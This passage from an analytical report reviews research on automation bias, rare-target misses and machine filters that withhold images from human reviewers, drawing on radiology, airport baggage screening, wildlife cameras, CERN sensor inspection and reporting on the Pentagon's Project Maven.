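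*Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) tested 16 military personnel with cues that were either 100% or 75% reliable. People noticed more of the unexpected targets near a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because they had learned to keep looking. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off with cues in an augmented-reality headset. The most effective cue was also the one people most often followed when it was wrong. So people may be less careful when they work with a more accurate detector, and adding up the separate test scores of person and detector would overestimate how well they do together.

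Radiology supplies much of the other evidence, because radiologists already use *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious areas of a scan. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found that people using such marks spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely, as Ridley reports in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*. People found more of the marked targets but missed more of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

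In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) used a detector that made many mistakes. Twenty students with no medical training learned to recognise a type of cancer and then judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions. Kunar had edited a cancer into 100 of the images. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those, a box marked the wrong place in 20, and the other 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images. The detector therefore had a recall of 60% and a precision of about 20%.

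The students missed the fewest cancers when the box was right, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.78, meaning that the boxes accounted for 78% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the design. In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, correct marks helped people find more cancers than they did in unaided search, but people missed many more when the mark was wrong or absent.

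The students' effort was uneven. Kunar excluded one who had answered 82.5% of the trials in one condition in less than a fifth of a second, and discarded 14.3% of the others' responses as too fast or too slow. Each session lasted about two hours. Radiologists would presumably try harder, but a camera operator on a quiet night shift may behave much like a bored student.

These errors may occur partly because people with cues stop searching sooner. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, link this to how relevant the cue is to the search. They also point out that people do not clearly remember where in a scene they have already looked, so a reviewer who has checked only the marked corner of a frame may not realise it.

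### Rare targets and the filter's effect on prevalence

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a machine. Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. The share they missed rose from 7% to 16% to 30%, as Kunar recounts. Later researchers have found this *low-prevalence effect* with driving hazards, baggage X-rays and moving displays, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experts show it too. When researchers added a mammogram known to contain a cancer to the normal work of trained readers, the readers missed it 30% of the time.

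Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people who rarely find anything give up sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people from the general population and traced the missed rare targets mainly to drifting attention. For moving displays, which are closest to surveillance video, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the idea that people give up too soon. If giving up early were the whole problem, making reviewers spend longer on each clip should solve it, but when Wolfe's group forced people to respond more slowly, it didn't help.

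A filter changes prevalence, which equals the filter's precision for a reviewer who sees only flagged clips. In the invented set of 10,000 clips, 0.2% of all clips are relevant, compared with 5.3% of the flagged ones. Based on interpolation between Wolfe's figures, the reviewer might miss about 20% of the 16 relevant clips in the flagged queue and find 13. Someone who watched all 10,000 clips would miss at least 30% of the 20 relevant ones and find at most 14. The filter loses four relevant clips but makes the others easier to notice, so the reviewer gets nearly the same result from 3% of the viewing. These estimates are rough, because figures from students looking at still images may not carry over to video.

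The same arithmetic shows that a reviewer's miss rate can fall while the whole system finds fewer relevant clips. The higher threshold flags 150 clips, 12 of them relevant. The reviewer might miss only 17% of those 12, but would then find about 10 relevant clips, compared with 13 at the lower threshold.

Low prevalence also makes it harder to audit a filter with a pass-through sample. Only about one withheld clip in 2,500 is relevant in the invented set, far below any level that Wolfe's group tested, so even careful reviewers may miss many of the relevant ones. If the sample is mixed with flagged clips, reviewers might also miss more of the relevant flagged clips, because adding 800 random withheld clips to the 300 flagged ones would reduce prevalence from 5.3% to about 1.5%. Planting some known relevant clips in the mixture would raise prevalence again.

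Few experiments use targets as rare as those in real screening. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that prevalence is well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Many laboratory studies use a prevalence of 10% because rarer targets require thousands of trials. These studies probably underestimate how often people miss the rarer targets.

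### Trusting an alert and trusting silence

Reviewers also learn how often the machine is right. Meyer's theory of warning systems distinguishes *compliance* with alerts from *reliance* on silence. A highly compliant operator drops other work and looks at once when an alert sounds, while a highly reliant operator sees no need to check when the system is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

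In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots each fly a simulated drone, search its video for small camouflaged targets on the ground, and watch gauges for ten equipment failures. One group had no failure alerts, and another had alerts that were always right. A third group's system gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers rated both faulty systems as 60% reliable and told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

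| | No alerts | Always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures noticed, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges, quiet periods | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground targets found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, almost as long as pilots without alerts took after a failure. They noticed fewer than half as many failures as the pilots without alerts. Pilots who expected misses reacted to alerts immediately, but when there was no alert, they spent more than three times as long watching the gauges as pilots with a perfect alert system. That left less time for the video, and they found fewer ground targets. The difference in the number of targets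 found is only suggestive (p = 0.10), since each group had about ten pilots.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, exposed 32 students to many more machine errors. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One version of the alert caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms. Another caught only eight and gave no false alarms. The students' ability to tell failures from normal readings, measured by a score called d′ (zero means guessing), was 3.03 without alerts, 2.61 with the version that missed failures and 2.04 with the version that gave false alarms. False alarms also made people worse at the joystick task while the alert was silent, apparently because they no longer trusted the silence either. Meyer's two kinds of trust are therefore not fully separate.

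The alert with 32 false alarms had a precision of 56%. The invented filter has a precision of 5.3%, so its reviewers would have much more reason to distrust it. A reviewer whose only job is the queue can't ignore an alert as a busy pilot can, but can dismiss it after a glance. Targets are more common in the queue than in unfiltered footage, which may keep reviewers more attentive, but they also learn from hundreds of false alarms to expect nothing. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger in a surveillance queue.

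When the alert in the students' experiment missed a failure, people caught it 95% of the time. They could do this because the gauge was in front of them, each failure stayed visible for at least 18 seconds, and they knew the alert missed things. A reviewer whose filter withholds images may have none of these advantages, and has to rely on the filter when it flags nothing, whether or not they trust it.

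### Advice that contradicts a first judgment

Accepting a wrong detection is the more familiar form of automation bias. Accounts of Project Maven officers accepting detections in quick succession raise this worry, and some laws now include duties to guard against it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

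In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20%. It rose to 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

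That curve is weak evidence of automation bias because it counts every change of answer, including changes made on good advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so it was sensible for many to accept help. The statistical model also predicted individual decisions only slightly better than one that left out participants' characteristics.

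In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Among the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted the participant's first answer, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds. A separate analysis included only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences. The predicted rates of following that advice were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

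Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. They also paid more attention to how well tested the source was, changing 8.5% of their answers when told it was extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing.

The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no chance to make such an error.

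Motivation and expertise also affect the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that matched their work, and three more studies of experts doing such tasks found only weak evidence of bias. Real analysts may therefore resist wrong advice better than students do, but they may still overlook rare targets, as the trained mammogram readers did.

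### Remedies

Showing cues only after the person has searched alone is one of the more promising remedies. In Kunar's first experiment, students either saw the boxes at once or could ask for them after giving an answer. Those given the choice asked in only 34% of trials. Making the boxes optional raised the share of cancers missed from 26% to 32% but cut false alarms from 30% to 17%. In a second experiment with 20 students, the boxes always appeared after a first answer, which the student could then change. This led to fewer misses overall than showing the boxes at once, with no increase in false alarms.

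American regulators already require radiologists to read a mammogram without the software's marks before they see it with them. But Du-Crow and colleagues found that people examined less of the image on the first pass when they knew marks would follow, as if they were relying on the software to catch what they missed. How far Kunar's result applies to professionals is uncertain. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, notes that few researchers have measured how such marks change how people search.

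Delayed cues could help a guard watching one live screen, but they can't help with thousands of hours of stored video because a person would first have to watch it all.

Telling people about the detector's weaknesses has given mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning changed little. A strong one, which told people not to use the marks, reduced misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong. When cancers were rarer, the strong warning reduced only false alarms. People still did worse with wrong marks in every experiment.

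*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* tested detectors of different accuracy on 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. People made worse decisions when they were told how accurate the detector was. This seems to conflict with the finding that cadets used information about testing sensibly, but the cadets received a short description rather than an accuracy figure and faced a different task. *The message matters* found that the way software phrases a yes-or-no recommendation also affects how well people detect rare cancers. An agency that adds a confidence score to its alerts should therefore test the display on its own reviewers.

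Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people look for a rare letter T among Ls. Inserting trials with known targets, and telling people afterwards whether they had been right, reduced the low-prevalence effect. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the inserted trials. Eye tracking showed that people had become better at directing their attention to items that resembled the practised target, but did not inspect more items. Planting clips of people climbing fences might therefore help a reviewer spot climbers but not someone who has collapsed.

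*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* seems less encouraging, since inserting such trials did no better than having two people screen each image. But double screening is a demanding comparison, and the inserted trials might still beat a single reader without them. Wolfe's group also had some success with known targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the group tried seven changes, and only short bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. False alarms also rose.

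Incentives may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards weakened the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* reports the same for both methods named in its title, although an employer could hardly keep giving reviewers false feedback. Showing people where they had already looked did not help, according to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*.

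### When the target is not on the screen

People can also judge a detector by its mistakes if they can see them. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched 48 short image sequences in which an AI highlighted the people it had detected, and evaluated how safe the system was. The AI highlighted everyone in some sequences, and in others it missed someone who was hard to see or someone in plain sight. Missing a person in plain sight is a useful warning that something is wrong with a detector. A filter that withholds every clip in which it detects nobody would remove that warning, because the reviewer would never see a clip of one undetected person, however obvious the person was.

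None of the remedies can recover a clip that the filter failed to flag, but an experiment could test how people interpret the absence of clips. Researchers could show one group all the footage of a road and another group only the flagged clips, leaving out a clip of a person walking there, and ask both groups whether the road was empty. They could then tell some of the second group how often the filter misses people, and see whether those participants became less certain or asked for the rest of the footage.

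## Tests in which the withheld images were checked afterwards

In a few fields, researchers can check what a filter withheld. They can build test images with known contents, label every image by hand, or wait to see whether a missed cancer causes symptoms. These methods give the best available measurements of misses, but the measurements come from X-rays, microscopes and wildlife cameras, and each setting differs from surveillance in ways that affect how to interpret the results.

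### Bags that no screener sees

Airports already filter checked luggage. A scanner examines every bag, and a screener sees the image only if the machine raises an alarm. According to Security World Market, a trade outlet, this *alarm-only viewing* has worked for years and greatly reduces the number of images people have to look at. Maguire and Dunn, who studied a checked-bag scanner for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe the screener's skill as telling harmless bags that set off the alarm from genuine threats.

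Screeners have traditionally viewed every image of a cabin bag, but that is changing. Bielby (2026) reports that in April 2026 the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) certified software from Smiths Detection that finds prohibited items in cabin bags, for use in alarm-only screening. The Netherlands and Germany had already approved it. ECAC (2026) also lists software from a second supplier, SeeTrue. SeeTrue, which sells the software, says some airports already use it for alarm-only screening and have gained speed. CATSA's *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's airport screening authority, describes tests of alarm-only screening at the authority's facility and preparations for an airport trial.

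There is little public information about what such software misses. ECAC's entry for SeeTrue lists the scanner, the software version and the trays, but no detection rate. CASRA, a Swiss research centre that also sells software to airports, covered ten suppliers in an older survey, *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). The suppliers that disclosed detection rates put them above 80% for almost all types of item, and often above 90%, with false alarms on up to 10% of harmless items. CASRA warns that the rates aren't comparable, because the suppliers did not use a common set of test items. Several suppliers said that their software does worse when objects overlap or lie at an awkward angle.

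If a detector finds 90% of knives, alarm-only screening lets one knife in ten through without a screener seeing the image. Whether that is worse than the old practice of having a screener view every image depends on how many of those missed knives the screener would have noticed.

### What the screener's look is worth

Explosives detectors draw a box around suspicious material in the X-ray image of a cabin bag. Airports can have a screener examine the image and decide whether the alarm is right, or they can send every flagged bag straight to a physical search, which researchers call an *automated decision*. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested both approaches with screeners at two airports. More explosives were detected with automated decisions than with on-screen judgment or no detector, but there were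 slightly more false alarms.

That result supports searching the bags a machine flags but not ignoring the bags it clears, although the word "automated" could suggest doing so. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, recommend searching every flagged bag but want screeners to keep viewing the images, because detectors still miss some bombs.

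*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an experiment that can separate the two questions. The researchers tested 100 professional screeners and analysed the results of 98. Each screener judged 384 X-ray images, 16 of which contained a bomb built into a laptop or another electrical device. Experts had drawn the detector's boxes by hand so that it flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. One group saw the electronics in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags. A third group worked without a detector.

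When the detector failed to flag a bomb, screeners missed it 60% of the time in trays and 82% of the time in bags. They also dismissed 42% of the correct alarms for trays and 54% for bags. One can use these rates to estimate the share of bombs that four kinds of checkpoint would find.

| How the checkpoint works | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| A screener views every image and decides | 54% | 39% |
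| A screener views only flagged images and decides | 44% | 35% |
| Staff search every flagged bag, and nobody views the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Staff search every flagged bag, and a screener views the rest | 85% | 80% |

The first row describes the experiment. The others assume that screeners would behave as they did in it and that a search always finds the bomb. On these assumptions, alarm-only viewing is the worst of the four if the screener can dismiss an alarm on screen, because the system then misses both the bombs that the machine didn't flag and those that the screener dismissed. Screeners who see only flagged images might take alarms more seriously, but about a quarter of the flagged images in the experiment contained a bomb, and at a real airport almost none would. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* reports an earlier experiment in which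 about three alarms in ten were correct, and screeners ignored roughly half of the correct ones when the target was difficult.

Bombs hidden inside electronics are unusually hard to see. Huegli and Chavaillaz's team used bombs that trained screeners generally recognise by their wires, detonators and batteries. The detector flagged 48 of the 64 bombs in a set of 534 images, so screeners who saw only flagged images would have missed the other 16. The team tested 112 screeners and analysed 99, who found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 bombs that the detector missed.

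Withholding an image does more harm if a person would have recognised what was in it. A reviewer might gain little from seeing a clip in which the intruder is ten pixels tall, but almost anyone would understand a clip of someone lying motionless in the middle of a car park.

In the same experiment, screeners were more likely to overlook a knife when the detector drew an on-screen box around a harmless object in the same bag. Knife detection differed by about eight percentage points between groups. The detector was designed to detect only explosives, but its false alarms still interfered with the search for knives. CASRA (2025) has since run an eye-tracking experiment on whether screeners look less carefully when software marks guns and knives, but had not analysed the data when it announced the experiment.

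### Fake threats on the screen

Airports also run seeded tests during ordinary shifts. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Screeners then get feedback, which they would otherwise seldom receive because real threats are so rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports use the method to show screeners threats more often, motivate staff and measure performance. Huegli and colleagues report that, together with covert tests, it raises the share of bags that seem to contain a threat to between 2% and 4%.

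The method produces far more data than any laboratory could. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 33* (2025) summarises a study of nearly four million responses from 1,437 screeners at a large European airport. The researchers compared night, early-morning and standard morning shifts, allowing for the season, the checkpoint and how busy it was. Screeners gave about 2% more false alarms at night and about 3% more in the early morning than on standard morning shifts, but found as many of the fake threats. This is somewhat reassuring about tired reviewers, although a camera operator who rarely sees a test item may not stay as alert as a screener who sees them every shift.

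Projection tests only the screener. The fake threat is added to a picture the scanner has already taken, so the test can't show whether the scanner would have flagged a real one. In an alarm-only system, it would measure how well screeners judge alarms but give no information about cleared bags. To test those, someone has to pack a replica bomb and send it through the scanner, as airports do in covert tests. The equivalent for a video filter is to have an actor climb the fence in front of the camera, because a clip inserted into the reviewer's queue skips the filter.

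### Fewer readers, or none

Breast screening has a slower check that needs no planted items. If screening misses a cancer, the woman may find a lump before her next appointment. Doctors call a cancer found this way an *interval cancer*, and health registers record it. Some interval cancers were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed, so their number only approximates the number of misses.

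In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. In the software group, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest with the software's help. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

Gommers and colleagues published the results on interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the group without AI. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, which were 80.5% and 73.8% of the known cancers in each group. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did not do worse by more than a set margin.

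The MASAI trial is strong evidence that software can select which mammograms need a second reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it can't show what happens when software withholds mammograms from everyone.

In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues simulated what would happen if radiologists never saw the mammograms that software scored lowest. They used past mammograms from 7,364 Swedish women, 547 of whom had breast cancer. Leaving the lowest-scoring 60% unread would have missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found. Leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3% of them, and 80% would have missed 2.6%. The software is now several years old, and a simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the higher-scoring mammograms.

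The losses grew quickly as the withheld share rose, and surveillance filters withhold a much larger share, 97% in the invented set of 10,000 clips and almost 99% in Queensland's traffic system. Surveillance also has no equivalent of the interval cancer. An untreated tumour usually brings the patient back to a doctor, but a man who climbs a fence, looks around and leaves may never appear in another record.

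### Animals cleared as background

Ecologists collect more photographs from aircraft and tree-mounted cameras than they can examine. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) measures how often sorting software discards photographs that contain an animal.

A general-purpose detector first draws a box around anything that might be an animal. An expert then labels the boxes in batches of 50, up to a total of 800. After each batch, the software compares every remaining box with the labelled ones that look most like it. If more than two-thirds of these show the same species, and the box is similar enough to at least one of them, the software assigns that species to the box. If more than two-thirds show background, it usually clears the box and nobody looks at it. Otherwise, the box stays in the pile for the expert.

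The researchers ran the software on four datasets that were already labeled, so they could count the animals it cleared by mistake. In two sets from ground cameras, it cleared 2.3% and 4.2% of the animals that the detector had boxed. In two aerial sets, it cleared 1.1% and 2.6%. When the researchers made it decide every case, the rates for the ground cameras rose to 7.3% and 9.2%. In the larger of those two sets, the number of lost animals rose from roughly 1,300 to 2,900.

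Deferral raised the share of boxes needing an expert from 7% to 20% in one set and from 2% to 20% in the other, so an agency that judged the software by how much reviewing it saved would have turned deferral off.

The software used one image model to recognise species and another to recognise background. Few users would know which model did which job, but this choice mattered even more. Swapping the two raised the share of animals wrongly cleared in the larger set from 4.2% to 13.2%.

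All these rates exclude animals that the detector never boxed. At the more lenient of two settings, the detector found 98.7% of animals in the ground-camera pictures and 97.4% in the aerial ones. The researchers also tested MegaDetector, which is intended for ground cameras. It found 96.8% of the animals in ground-camera pictures but only 47.9% in aerial ones. Recall measured on street cameras could be just as poor a guide to what the same software would find in drone video.

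The sorting method would be harder to use for surveillance. Between 66% and 86% of the boxes in these datasets contained animals, so the expert's labels soon included plenty of examples. If only 0.2% of clips are relevant, as in the invented set, 800 clips chosen at random would include one or two relevant ones. The software needs at least four labelled examples of a class to recognise it. Until it had them, it would have to defer relevant clips to a person, and it might clear any that looked like ordinary scenes.

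### Normal images in the inspector's queue

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, staff inspect silicon sensors for a new particle detector by photographing the surface through a microscope. A typical scan produces several hundred pictures, and most show nothing wrong. In *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023), Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya describe a filter that picks out the pictures with scratches, stains or dust.

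All 5,030 pictures from 15 scans were labelled by hand. The filter had missed 12 of about 470 flawed pictures, a recall of 97.5%, and 62% of the pictures it flagged were flawed. It classified 85% of all the pictures as normal. Ten of the 12 misses were light scratches or small specks of dust, and the other two were flaws of a kind new to the filter.

In everyday use, the system also shows the inspector 10% of the pictures it judged normal. This is partly to minimize misses and partly because, Grönroos and colleagues argue, people who saw only flagged pictures would have "a natural tendency to approve all images as anomalous" and trust the filter.

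For these 15 scans, a 10% sample would add about 430 pictures to the roughly 745 flagged ones. At two seconds each, the extra pictures would take the inspector only about a minute per scan. But the sample would contain only about one of the 12 misses on average, so estimating recall this way would take many scans.

The argument about inspectors is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by comparing inspectors with and without the extra pictures. It also applies less well to surveillance. Most flagged pictures at CERN are flawed, so inspectors can easily get into the habit of agreeing with the filter. A surveillance reviewer whose queue is 95% false alarms is more likely to habitually dismiss alarms. For surveillance, the better reason to copy CERN is that the extra images provide an ongoing check on the filter.

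CERN's software can also miss a flaw because of its position in the picture rather than its appearance. The software divides each picture into a fixed grid of squares and examines them one by one, so it can miss a flaw that lies across a grid line. Grönroos and colleagues propose a second pass with the grid shifted by half a square. Surveillance software that cuts a large aerial image into tiles could have the same weakness.

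They also retrained the filter with about twice as many examples of flaws. On a separate test with 136 flawed pictures, recall rose from 94.9% to 96.3%. This is a difference of only two pictures, which is weak evidence that retraining reduced misses. False alarms also fell.

### Events and postures on video

Video takes longer to label than photographs, and a single recall figure can hide large differences between types of event. The VESSI pipeline, for example, did much worse on shootings than on robberies, so the average would be of little use to an agency concerned mainly with guns.

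Differences between people in the same scene are harder to measure, because a real kneeling worker is seldom in the same place and light as a standing one. Computer-generated scenes avoid this problem, and the software that draws them also records where every person is. Agarwal and colleagues used such scenes to show that a detector misses more people on building sites when they kneel or bend. They then tested whether this was only because a kneeling person takes up less of the picture.

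The researchers selected 130 people who did not overlap much with others and were clear of the edge of the image. The detector's recall was 29 percentage points lower for people who were kneeling, bending or in other poses than for people who were standing. Size explained less than half of this gap. It narrowed to 18 points when the researchers shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and to 25 points when they enlarged the posed figures to standing height.

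A second detector, OWLv2, which searches for whatever a written prompt describes, showed a smaller gap. Across all 968 people in the scenes, its recall was about 15 points lower for the varied poses, and 10 points lower after the researchers matched the figures' heights. In the smaller group of 130, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

A higher-resolution or closer camera would capture each person in more pixels. Judging by these results, the first detector would then find more people but would still miss crouching people more often than standing people. An operator who tested the detector only with people walking past the camera would not discover this difference.

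## Project Maven: what is known about filtered drone and satellite video

The filter that American forces use on drone and satellite video has no public answer key like those in the wildlife and building-site tests. Much of what the public knows about the filter comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who drew on hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) praises the book as even-handed, but points out that people who lead military projects usually try to control information about them and may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

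### From watching video to confirming detections

When Project Maven began in 2017, analysts sometimes managed to examine as little as 4% of their drone video, Manson says in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*. They also missed things in the video they did watch. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

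Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, proposed running software on the video before analysts watched it. According to Kraus, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In a later demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever the model recognised a certain kind of object. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017.

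The first models were crude. Some came from commercial software that recognised wedding cakes and bridal veils, as Manson explains in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*. They mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus.

The team still fielded its software by the end of 2017, but accounts of how well it worked differ sharply. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that an algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after trials began in the Middle East. Special operators in Somalia received Maven's software that December, found it useless and disconnected it.

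Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software's flickering marks annoyed the analysts. It judged each frame of video separately, so it might detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next. It also annoyed them by marking everything it recognised, whether or not they cared about it. Both accounts could be true even of the same software. A detector that finds a truck in 80% of frames will miss it in an average of six frames a second in video that runs at 30 frames a second.

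Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the analysts and persuade them to try again. Together they adjusted the display. For example, they had to decide whether to mark a person with a box, which leaves the person visible, or with a blob, which could cover whatever the person had on their shoulder. Even if analysts saw every frame, a blob could hide a weapon or the fact that a supposed weapon was a shovel.

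At this stage Maven only added cues to a feed that analysts could still watch. Military users typically sent its detections to the program they already used to view drone video. By the end of 2018 Maven had reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and its algorithms were also processing photographs, text and security-camera feeds.

Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Cukor had wanted Google to build a digital map on which a user could click a dot and see what was there. He turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build it, and it became the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models examine drone or satellite imagery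 and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or weapons available nearby, order a strike and watch its effects without leaving the program.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. The program prompted soldiers to confirm its choice, and once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise shows how the analyst's task had changed from working out what is in a raw feed to judging whether one object is a tank.

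Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 describes the same change across a whole unit. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six steps in the cycle that leads to a strike. With Maven, software took over three of them and a person supervised the software at a fourth, which left people in full charge of only the decision to act and the action itself. One officer described accepting the algorithm's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may be automation bias, depending on how often the detections were right and how many the officer rejected. Accepting them quickly would be reasonable if 99 in 100 were real tanks, but reckless if half were rocks.

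### How widely commands use it

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or a field such as space, now use the Maven Smart System, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. According to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a military news item about a 2026 exercise, the Army's V Corps calls the system a "digital spotter" for thousands of hours of surveillance video. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

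CSIS cites an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's imagery from its satellites in 2022. Keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year, and the Pentagon collects far more imagery than Maxar. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the AI's labels, but at this volume they cannot also search everything it left unlabelled.

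The system also needs fewer staff than before. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. This is strong evidence that Maven makes targeting faster, but it doesn't measure recall. Twenty people also have much less time than 2,000 to look through unflagged imagery and notice something odd.

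Some users now see a summary of the detections instead of the detections themselves. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that large language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces many of Maven's vision models, issues some intelligence reports that no person has written or edited. If the vision model misses a convoy, a language model working only from its detections will miss it too, and the resulting report may still seem complete.

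### What the accuracy figures measure

Several accuracy figures for Maven are public. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation published by The Intercept, relays a lower figure from Manson's book for the first models in unfamiliar terrain. The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from Bloomberg, and Nordot repeats its figures.

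| Period | Reported result | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017, drone video in the Middle East | About 80% accuracy after a week | Trajectory Magazine |
| First generation of models, new terrain | Detection accuracy below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Early operations | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Published in 2024, identifying tanks | Soldiers 84%, software about 60%, software in snow 30% | Nordot |

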